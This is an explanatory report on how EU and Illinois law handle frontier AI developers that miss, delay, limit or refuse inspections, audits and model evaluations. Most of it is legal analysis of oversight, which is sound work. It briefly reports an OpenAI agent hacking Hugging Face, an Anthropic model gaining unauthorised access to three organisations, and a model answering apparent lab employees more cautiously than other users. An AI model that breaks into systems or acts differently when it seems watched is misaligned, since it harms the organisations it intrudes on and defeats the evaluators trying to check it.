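# What happens when a frontier AI developer misses, postpones or refuses an inspection or audit

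## What an inspection of an AI developer involves and how access fails

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outsiders see little of how these companies build and test their models, and much of the information they would need is confidential. Governments have therefore begun to write laws, and companies to sign voluntary agreements, that give access to regulators, hired auditors or specialist testers. These checks sometimes fall through, happen late or cover only part of what they should, and sometimes the company refuses them. A failed visit is any check that does not take place as planned, whoever is at fault. The consequences depend a good deal on the type of check.

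### Inspection, audit and evaluation

Writers on AI use words such as "inspection" and "audit" almost interchangeably, but the checks differ in who orders them, who pays, and whether anyone can force the company to cooperate.

An inspection is a check that a public authority orders under its legal powers and carries out itself or through someone acting for it. Public money usually funds it, and a company that refuses access risks a penalty. The European Commission, for instance, can demand access to a model by formal decision under the EU AI Act.

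An audit is a check against stated requirements by an independent body. Usually the company hires and pays the auditor, either voluntarily or because a statute requires it. The auditor works under a contract and has no power to search, so it can only make requests and record the responses. If the law requires an audit, a regulator may be able to punish the company for not getting one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what such audits might look like for AI. Outside auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. The paper recommends auditing the whole company, because a flagship product can pass every test while a riskier internal version, or a poorly guarded copy of the model, goes unexamined.

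An evaluation tests a model's capabilities or safeguards, such as whether the model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. It may be part of an inspection or audit, or stand alone. Developers invite private groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, to run evaluations. Philanthropy and the developers fund most of the private groups, which generally cannot compel developers to cooperate. The EU's code of practice does call on developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access, as Fortune (2026) reports.

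Official and private checks can overlap. A government can license private bodies to do the assessing, as the proposed US FRONTIER Act would with its independent verification organisations, which gives a private check some of the weight of an official one. An auditor who hopes the developer will renew its contract also has a reason to treat refused access as a scheduling problem. Brundage and colleagues worry about this and list other ways to pay auditors (through insurers, a pool of money that a regulator administers, or a levy on the industry), though they think there is too little evidence to recommend any one of them.

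### What the visitor needs to see

The simplest form of access is black-box access, in which the tester sends prompts to the model through an interface and reads the replies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes two deeper levels. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word of output, or lets the tester train the model further on chosen data. White-box access includes the architecture, the training data and the weights, the numbers that training produces and that more or less are the model. Testers often also want a version with the safety filters off, because they can learn little from a refusal about what the model could do if the filters failed.

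Much of the important evidence is outside the model. An auditor may need source code, training records, internal risk assessments, incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs. Records of how the company used its computing power help to show whether it carried out an undisclosed training run. Auditors may also need access to staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." Inspectors may also need access to the premises and the data centre, where they can compare the hardware with what the company has declared.

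An auditor needs more of this access when the audience is less willing to take claims on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", each adding to the access of the level below it.

| Level | Time | Access added | What the auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface, filters on or off; some internal documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
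| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; computing records; interviews across departments | Undisclosed systems, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or decision; internal safety communications | Compromised monitoring, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; short-notice visits to facilities; tests on hardware samples | Entirely new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year |

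The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to the costs and says that auditors could already do only the lowest level in January 2026. Many of its authors also work for organisations that do such assessments, so they have an interest in deep access. I doubt this undermines the central point, because it is close to a matter of logic that someone who sees only what the company chooses to send cannot rule out that the company held something back.

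In practice, outside evaluators have had much less access than the table describes. According to the same paper, most had no more access than an ordinary customer at the end of 2025, and they rarely if ever saw training data or model internals. By November 2026, OpenAI had promised four outside groups broader access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on what each assessment needs, it covers unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the company's own researchers.

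### How a visit fails

Access can break down in six main ways.

- Missed: the check does not happen when it should. Developers frequently change their systems, Brundage and colleagues note, without giving outsiders the early access they would need to update a risk assessment.
- Postponed: the check happens late, as when a developer opens access only after the changed system is already in use.
- Limited in scope: the visitor gets in but cannot see everything relevant. None of OpenAI's four groups can read its internal Slack messages, according to a safety researcher in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026); OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen them.
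- Made subject to conditions: the company attaches terms. Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October 2026, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.
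- Openly refused: a regulator demands to run its own tests on the weights, say, and the developer answers no.
- Cancelled by the inspector: an auditor may turn down the riskiest systems, Brundage and colleagues warn, for fear of a lawsuit out of all proportion to the fee.

The example of open refusal is hypothetical. I suspect this is because access to frontier models has mostly been voluntary, so a company that dislikes an evaluator can choose not to invite it.

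A developer can also use delays and conditions to block an inspection without explicitly refusing it. For example, it might grant a week of access but cap queries so low that the tests would take a month. This is constructive refusal, and a regime that penalises only explicit refusal will not cover it.

Tests can stall for several reasons. The servers may time out, as they do with very large and slow models. Export controls may bar a foreign member of the team from seeing certain material, or the evaluators may underestimate how much computing power they need. The company may also have capped access on purpose. The model is untested in every case, so the cause does not matter to anyone relying on the result, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding on a punishment. A measure that protects the public, such as a warning or a pause, can therefore reasonably apply without fault, whereas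 a fine or a prosecution requires someone to be at fault.

This makes the company's stated reason important, and security is the hardest reason to judge. Inspectors and companies can often settle the matter through managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets while still answering the inspector's question. An auditor might work on a company laptop, in a company building, under a strict confidentiality agreement. But some limits can compromise the test. Brundage and colleagues say that secure test environments should stop the developer from observing or influencing the tests, since it could otherwise prepare its models for them. Reuters reports that the measures against leaks under discussion in October 2026 included having company staff observe the embedded evaluators as they worked. Staff may be able to watch the evaluators without seeing the tests, but someone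 would have to design a way to do this.

### What can follow, from mildest to most severe

The mildest response is to record the failure. Auditors do this with a scope limitation, a written statement that they could not examine something they needed to. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list what the audit left out and why, including denial of access. Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, already contain something similar. Under these terms, Apollo will name the questions it could not assess, and if OpenAI declines to formally confirm something Apollo learned from staff, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

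Brundage and colleagues say that when a developer refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, meaning they should count the refusal against the company, with arbitration if the two sides disagree. They cite financial auditing standards as precedent. I think the usual practice in financial auditing is somewhat gentler, because an auditor who cannot get the evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one rather than presuming the worst.

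Next, the auditor or the company can notify a regulator, which makes a private dispute an official matter. This achieves little unless the regulator has powers of its own. One such power is the periodic penalty, a fine that grows with each day of non-compliance. The penalty is meant to secure access, so the daily amount has to be large compared with what the company gains from a day's delay. A court order goes further, because a company that still refuses is then defying a judge.

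Interim suspension temporarily halts a product, licence, certificate or activity while the dispute over access or risk remains unresolved. Brundage and colleagues propose a weaker version, in which a certificate lapses or drops a grade when the system changes materially, until someone has reviewed the change. Losing the certificate doesn't stop anyone from running the model. Exclusion from the market goes further and blocks sales in the territory concerned. In a partial form of exclusion, governments refuse to buy unaudited AI for uses such as health or defence. The most severe sanction is criminal liability, for the company or for named individuals, which fits best where someone deliberately obstructed the inspector, lied or destroyed evidence.

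The order is only rough. A month's suspension of a company's main model could easily cost it more than a criminal fine.

### What is different about AI

Inspectors in most industries have to visit a site, but much AI testing happens over the internet. This makes it cheap and quick to arrange but leaves testers unsure which model they are testing. Brundage and colleagues report that providers under heavy load have swapped in weaker versions of a model without telling the evaluators. Auditors can partly guard against this by comparing the statistical "signature" of the model they are testing with that of the version customers use, but the tools for doing so are still at an early stage.

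Even an honest developer may update its model during a test, which can invalidate the earlier results, and a conclusion that was accurate in March may be misleading by April. A missed visit is therefore hard to make up, because inspectors who come later examine a different model. A model's behaviour can also vary with who appears to be using it. Krywko describes work by the non-profit lab Transluce, whose researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the identity they presented to the model. The effects were small on average, but the model tended to answer apparent AI-lab employees more cautiously. Inspectors who identify themselves to the model may therefore get different answers from those an ordinary user would get.

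The weights are also unusually attractive to thieves, since whoever copies them has the model without the cost of training it. Hurel and colleagues list ways in which outside access could help a thief, including stolen login credentials and accounts that stay open after the work has ended. They acknowledge that some of these threats are hypothetical, and most of their examples come from settings other than evaluations. One example is close to an evaluation. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. A developer that cites security as its reason for limiting a visit may well be sincere, but security is also a convenient excuse, and an outsider without access has trouble telling which it is.

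Access can also fail through delay. Evaluators rarely get a model more than a few weeks before launch, according to Brundage and colleagues, and often get it only days before. A developer that postpones a three-week test by three weeks may have released the model before the test begins. A court order for access two months after that would come too late to affect the release decision, although the inspector may still find reasons to withdraw the model.

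## The EU AI Act: access by decision and fines for refusal

Under the EU AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, the European Commission can order a developer to give access to a model and can fine it for refusing. The Commission is the EU's executive, and it acts here mostly through a department called the AI Office. It supervises "providers" of general-purpose AI models, which are the companies that put models with a wide range of uses on the EU market. Providers have extra duties for the most capable models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, so this section relies mostly on the legal texts rather than on how they have been applied.

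### From a request for documents to a fine

The Commission would normally start by requesting documents. *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, lets it ask a provider for the technical documentation the provider must keep under the Act, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company stays responsible for what they send.

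The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting information, access or corrective measures. Before an access request, they would discuss how the provider tests the model internally and what safeguards it has. The dialogue is optional at every stage, so a provider cannot refuse access on the ground that no dialogue took place.

The AI Office can also test the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. Article 92 allows this on two grounds. The first is to check compliance, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission. This ground does not require a prior information request. A provider that gives incomplete answers to information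 requests therefore does little to protect its model from testing, and may give the Commission grounds to test it.

The access request must also state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for failing to give access. The people authorised to represent the company must then provide access.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider, where "necessary and appropriate", to comply with its basic obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so a provider can prevent such a request by blocking the evaluation. Even without an evaluation, the Commission can ask for a model to be restricted or withdrawn, so this harsher measure is formally easier to reach after a refusal. The Commission would still have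 to show that the measure was necessary, which is hard to do for a model it has not tested.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's substantive rules, ignoring an information request or answering it misleadingly, not carrying out a corrective measure, or failing to give access for an evaluation. It can therefore fine a provider for refusing access without proving that anything was wrong with the model. The maximum fine is the same for refusing access as for breaking the substantive rules, even if the provider refuses in order to hide a serious breach.

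The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. If access failed because the provider's servers timed out, the Commission would have to show at least negligence. In setting the fine, it must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and take into account the provider's commitments, including those under the code of practice.

It is doubtful whether the Commission can impose daily penalties on a model provider. The phrase "fine or periodic penalty payment" appears in Article 101's sentence on setting the amount and in the Commission's procedural rules on time limits, but the sentence that gives the Commission its power mentions only fines. The drafters most likely carried the phrase over from another law. If so, each extra week of refusal can push the fine up towards the ceiling, but no separate penalty builds up daily, and a developer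 whose fine is already near the ceiling has less reason to give in.

### What the Commission can demand in an access decision

Article 92 gives little practical detail, so the European Commission set out procedural rules in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). A draft was open for comment from 12 March to 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Commission adopted the final version on 20 July, and the rules took effect on 10 August. They add no new substantive duties, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes, but they make the existing duty to give access much more concrete.

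When the Commission orders access by formal decision, the decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including the time limit. The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. Within that limit it can go very deep, and may include:

- black-box access through an interface, or access from inside the company's own systems;
- the source code;
- the weights;
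- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running.

The access can match every level that the provider gives its own employees, and the rules do not set this as a maximum. A provider would struggle to argue that a tool its own safety researchers use every day is too sensitive for anyone to use, but it could still argue that the particular evaluation doesn't need it. For example, a test of whether a chatbot helps with cyberattacks might need a version without safety filters but not a copy of the weights, and the provider could challenge a decision that demanded the weights.

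The Commission's decision may also counter constructive refusal by setting minimum requirements for performance, latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much it can process in a given time). Providers must also make sure that no technical or other constraint will "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A developer that capped queries too low for the tests to finish would breach this duty, and would probably count as having failed to give access under Article 101. No court has yet ruled on how severe the constraint has to be.

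The Commission treats a file as never received if it does not open, contains malware or has a signature the Commission cannot verify. However, it must tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem.

The provision on logging is more contentious. The Commission may require the provider to disable any logging that could track its access to the model, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This addresses Brundage and colleagues' worry about developers watching the tests, but security teams use the same logs to detect intruders with stolen credentials. The words "to the extent necessary" leave room for a compromise, such as a log of connections that doesn't record the prompts, or one that only a third party can read. The rules don't include any such arrangement, so the Commission and the provider would have to negotiate it for each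 evaluation.

### Which reasons a provider can give

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation lists acceptable excuses. There is no exemption for trade secrets, security or a conflict with another country's export controls. The protections for secrets mostly apply after the provider has handed the material over. For example, independent experts must keep it confidential and maintain security protocols, and the Commission may disclose business secrets from its case file only under set conditions.

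A provider that cannot meet the deadline, for example because of a technical problem, can ask for more time. It must ask before the deadline expires and give its reasons. The Commission will consider whether those reasons are substantiated and whether the delay would harm the investigation. An imminent product launch would make the Commission less willing to wait.

The provider can also challenge the decision in court. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, states that the Court of Justice of the European Union can review all Commission decisions under the Act. Under the EU treaties, a legal challenge does not automatically suspend a decision, but the court can order a suspension. A provider that keeps refusing access while it sues therefore risks having refused unlawfully for months if it loses.

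Some companies may object to who evaluates their model rather than to the evaluation itself. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, any earlier appointment to do evaluations for the Commission, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months.

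This last factor could complicate the choice of evaluator, because many of the groups with experience of testing frontier models gained it by working with the developers. Apollo Research, for instance, has an agreement with OpenAI. The Commission only has to take such contracts into account, so they do not automatically bar an evaluator, but a developer that wanted to delay an evaluation could cite them to object to the evaluator.

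A provider that doubts an expert's independence, expertise or other qualifications may submit "reasoned observations". If these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria, the Commission may end the appointment, but does not have to. It can also remove an expert whose independence later comes into serious doubt or who fails to protect confidential information. A provider that objects to an expert must still give access on time or obtain an extension.

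### From refusal to penalty

If the provider has refused and the deadline has passed, the Commission can open proceedings for a fine. It must send the provider its preliminary findings before deciding, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes that contain only evidence, and the Commission may disregard anything that arrives late.

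Once it has the preliminary findings, the company can also ask for access to the Commission's file. It receives every document the findings mention, with other people's business secrets redacted. A small number of the company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts receive the rest of the file, normally without redactions, but must not share its contents with the company. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them. If the Commission finds no ground for a fine, it closes the case by decision. It can reopen the case if it later learns that it relied on incomplete or misleading information.

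If the Commission imposes a fine, the company can challenge it in the Court of Justice. The court has unlimited jurisdiction over the fine and may cancel, reduce or increase it, so an appeal carries some risk for the company.

These safeguards are reasonable for a penalty, but they take time. Even if the access decision set a two-week deadline and the Commission sent its findings the day the deadline passed, it could not impose a fine for another three weeks. Five weeks in total is unrealistically fast, yet it would usually still be too slow to allow a test before launch, so a fine can only discourage later refusals.

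A company cannot expect to escape a fine by waiting. The Commission has five years to impose one, and if the conduct continues, that period begins when it stops. For a refusal that lasted from March to September 2027, the period would start in September. Every investigative step restarts it, including a new information request, a request for access or an invitation to a structured dialogue. The Commission must impose any fine within ten years, plus any time the matter spends in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period.

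The public may not hear about any of this. Articles 92 and 101 do not require the Commission to announce that a provider has refused access, or the provider to tell its customers. The Commission informs the AI Board about fines "as appropriate". A business that builds products on the model could keep using it for months without knowing that the provider had refused the Commission access.

### Whether access includes entry to premises

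The implementing regulation's reference to "infrastructure used for hosting" a model is better read as covering access to servers through a login, without a right to enter a data centre. Article 92 allows the Commission to request access through interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which describes a login but not a search of a building. Neither text mentions premises, seals or the questioning of staff. The Commission wrote the implementing regulation to set out the details of evaluations under Article 92, and could not use it to give itself a power that the Act had not granted.

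The wording of EU product law supports the same conclusion, because the legislators spelled out the power of entry there. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the authorities that check goods on the EU market can carry out unannounced on-site inspections. They can enter any premises, land or means of transport that a business uses for its trade, to find breaches and obtain evidence. Article 92 grants no comparable powers and does not refer to that regulation. The Commission can also enter company premises in competition cases, but under separate legislation.

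The AI Office supervises some AI systems as well as models. A system is the product that people use, such as a chatbot, and the model is the underlying AI that it runs on. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office is responsible for systems that a company builds on its own model and for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Any inspection powers that come with this role apply to the system. Using them to examine a model that the developer had refused to open under Article 92 would invite a challenge.

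On this reading, a developer that turned AI Office staff away from its building but gave them the remote access they had ordered would not breach Article 92. The Commission could still visit by agreement, and might have to if the company proposed to show its weights only on a secure machine in its own offices. But it could not insist on checking a data centre's hardware against the company's declarations, or on interviewing engineers. It would have to send written questions under Article 91 and hope to learn the rest through the structured dialogue. This gap matters if auditors need access to people as much as Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, believes.

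### Whether refusal alone can take a model off the market

The nearest thing to an interim suspension is in Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation. Before the Commission opens proceedings for a fine, it can order urgent measures against a provider, including keeping a model off the market. It must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight, and the case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

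A refusal easily satisfies the requirement of an infringement, because providers must give the Commission the access it lawfully requests. A written refusal is very clear evidence of the infringement.

The risk of serious damage is much harder to show. A refusal prevents the Commission from learning what the model can do, but that lack of knowledge is not evidence of a risk. A company might refuse because it has found something alarming, because its lawyers think the request goes too far, or because it distrusts the security of the Commission's computers. The Commission could argue that an untested frontier model is dangerous enough by default, but then the requirement of serious damage would add nothing in any case about a frontier model, which the drafters are unlikely to have intended.

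The product rules take a similar approach. The consolidated text from EUR-Lex (2024) requires authorities to base a finding of serious risk on an assessment of the hazard and its likelihood. An authority that cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information may not presume a serious risk, but it may ask its counterpart in another member state to obtain the information. The counterpart normally has 30 days to supply what is relevant.

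Refusal alone probably does not justify interim measures, but refusal combined with other evidence could. If the scientific panel had issued an alert, or the model had recently broken into another company's systems, the Commission would have an independent reason to fear serious damage. The refusal would then strengthen the case for urgency, because the Commission could not check in the ordinary way whether that fear was justified. In each case, the Commission would have to explain where the risk came from.

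A provider might also challenge Article 5(3) itself. The Commission adopted the implementing regulation under Articles 92 and 101 of the Act, which allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings about fines. Neither article mentions interim measures, and blocking a product from the market looks like more than a procedural detail. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it ask for a model's restriction or withdrawal, and that Article 5(3) only allows this to happen earlier in an emergency. Both arguments are reasonable, and the first company to receive such an order will have good reason to test them.

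The right to be heard is also less clear in an emergency. Under the product rules, a business normally gets at least 10 working days to comment before an authority acts. If urgency rules this out, the authority must hear the business as soon as possible afterwards and review the measure promptly. Article 5(3) has no equivalent, which gives a provider another ground for complaint.

### How the Commission has used its powers

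In May 2026, three months before its enforcement powers began, the Commission still relied on developers to provide access voluntarily. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed the offer, but the Commission had not yet decided whether the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency or the Commission's digital department would receive access.

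Talks with Anthropic moved more slowly. The Commission had held "four to five meetings" with the company about its Mythos model without getting access, and Regnier would not tell a journalist whether it had formally asked for any. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos by then, but it too depended on Anthropic's consent. When asked how the Commission would keep a model safe, Regnier said only that it would take the necessary precautions. Anthropic had not refused access in the legal sense, because the Commission could not yet compel any developer to provide it, but the two developers responded very differently while access was voluntary.

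The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv about the move without naming the companies (*EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of information requests. One covered safety and security, including outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

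Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, while Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date seems more likely, since Mätzler's firm acts as the EU representative of model providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a model provider into thinking that a reply is optional. According to Mondaq, a company has no duty to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, and risks a fine only if its answer is incorrect or misleading. Article 91 contains no such distinction for models. The provider must supply the information, and the Commission can fine it for failing to comply.

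etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that by mid-September the Commission was also building its own secure test environments, in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer can hardly be expected to send its weights to an authority that cannot store them safely, but once the Commission can, developers will have a weaker security excuse for refusing access in any future dispute.

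In October, Virkkunen spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. The requests concerned two incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. If it also finds their formal answers insufficient, it will have met the condition for a compliance evaluation under Article 92.

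On 11 October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. Arab48 notes that a request for information does not establish wrongdoing by a company. By early December 2026, no access decision under Article 92 and no fine for refusing access appears to have become public. The Commission may have obtained what it wanted by agreement, or it may not have asked yet.

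### Which models the rules cover now

The start of enforcement depends on when a company placed each model on the EU market. The obligations for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission can already enforce them against providers of models released there after that date. For models that were on the market before then, enforcement begins in August 2027, according to PPC Land. The Commission can therefore order a developer to give access to a new model now, but cannot do the same for the developer's older models until August 2027, even if they are still widely used.

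Releasing the weights under an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk, as Arab48 explains. A company based outside the EU is not exempt either if it supplies the model there.

Models that a company has built but not released are the hardest case. They may be its most capable models, and a timetable that starts at market release does not fit them well. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents, Bot Mutiny reports. A developer resisting an access decision for an unreleased model would probably start by arguing that the Commission had no power to request access.

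---

I left out Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (S8). The researcher's tool blocked the Article 75 page with an instruction not to look for it elsewhere, which appears to cover this text too. The requested check of Article 75 as amended is therefore missing, and the answer on premises covers only model evaluations under Article 92.

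## Audit laws in US states and South Korea's power to enter premises

Illinois requires the largest developers to hire a private auditor every year, whereas in the EU the Commission decides when to examine a model. The Illinois duty has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026), after the state Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028, unless Congress overrides state AI laws first, so no developer has missed one yet and the consequences have to be inferred from the statute.

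### What Illinois auditors check, and who hires them

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the duty begins. For example, if its revenue first passed $500 million in 2028, it would qualify on 1 January 2029 and the duty would begin around 1 April.

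The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally, so Illinois avoids much of the EU's uncertainty about unreleased models.

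The auditor mostly checks whether the company kept its own promises. If the company's framework commits it to testing every new model to see whether it could help with biological weapons, the auditor must find out whether the company ran those tests, but doesn't have to repeat them. A developer with a vague framework therefore gives its auditor less to check. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the bill was signed, describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole law. The audit in the enacted law is narrower and doesn't cover, for instance, the separate duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

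The developer chooses and pays the auditor without needing approval from any state body. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the Act doesn't stop a developer from replacing an auditor it finds too demanding.

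### Access and security protocols

In Illinois, the auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. This is a broad right to documents, but it is less clear whether "materials" includes a working copy of the model, and the word doesn't naturally describe interviews with staff. The auditor could argue that interviews are unavoidable, because the report must assess whether the company has given senior staff real power to carry out the rules. Nobody has the job of settling such a dispute during the audit, so the auditor and its client have to agree on what is reasonably necessary. An EU access decision would settle the question in advance.

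The developer may impose security protocols to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, US national security or public safety. The Act gives examples:

- limits on taking notes;
- limits on copying, keeping or removing materials;
- review on the company's premises;
- confidentiality requirements.

McDermott describes these as "reasonable security protocols", but the word "reasonable" does not appear in that part of the enacted text. The protocols must still serve one of the listed purposes, and the auditor still has a right of access. A developer that gave an auditor two days in a locked room to read 50,000 pages of test logs, without letting them take notes, would have trouble reconciling that with its duty to give access.

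A complete ban on notes would also conflict with the auditing standards that auditors must follow under the Act, since an auditor normally has to document the evidence for its conclusions. The legislators evidently expected auditors to keep records, because the Act exempts their "work papers" and "notes" from public records requests if the state obtains them. As a workable compromise, the auditor could take notes on a company machine and the company could keep them in a sealed file. The Act neither requires nor prohibits this.

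None of the listed concerns entitles the developer to withhold necessary materials altogether. Security and trade secrets justify conditions on access and redactions in the published report, but the Act does not list them as grounds for refusal.

### What the report contains and who sees it

The audit report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations;
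- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls;
- the people who took part in the audit, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them;
- the method and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

The auditor doesn't have to list what it couldn't see. But the right of access is part of Section 10, so a developer that withholds necessary materials has deviated from the section the auditor is checking, and the auditor has to describe the deviation if it is material. The auditor could also disclose the gap when describing the information it reviewed. A careful auditor would do both, but one that wanted to keep the client could describe only what it saw and leave readers to work out what was missing.

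The report goes first to the developer. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. A developer would find it hard to justify redacting a bare statement that it withheld its training records, since the statement reveals nothing about their contents.

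The developer must keep the unredacted report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact their copy too. An official who suspects a redaction hides a refusal would probably need the Attorney General to obtain the full version through ordinary legal powers.

### Missed, late and refused audits

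The Act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor, but sets no date for finishing the audit. The 30-day publication period begins only when the developer receives the report, so it doesn't begin while an audit is stalled. A developer could reasonably read the Act as allowing it to hire its first auditor in December 2028 and publish the findings well into 2029.

The Act has no procedure for postponing an audit and doesn't list acceptable reasons for doing so. Neither the developer nor the auditor has to notify the state when the auditor doesn't get access. The Act doesn't provide for interim suspension, so the developer can keep training and selling its models during a dispute.

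The developer is liable if it "fails to have a third party perform an independent audit". This wording clearly covers a developer that never hires an auditor. It doesn't require fault, so a developer whose auditor quit in November could formally be in breach even if the developer had cooperated throughout. The Attorney General could allow for this by not suing, or by asking for a small penalty, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

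Refused access is harder to punish because the penalty section doesn't list it separately. The Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without the necessary materials is not the audit the Act requires. The argument is good because the access right is in the same subsection as the audit duty, and the penalty section refers to that subsection. The developer could reply that it hired an auditor who produced a report, and that courts should read penalty clauses narrowly. That reply would be stronger if the developer had withheld only one folder than if it had shown the auditor almost nothing.

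### Penalties and the auditor's route to the state

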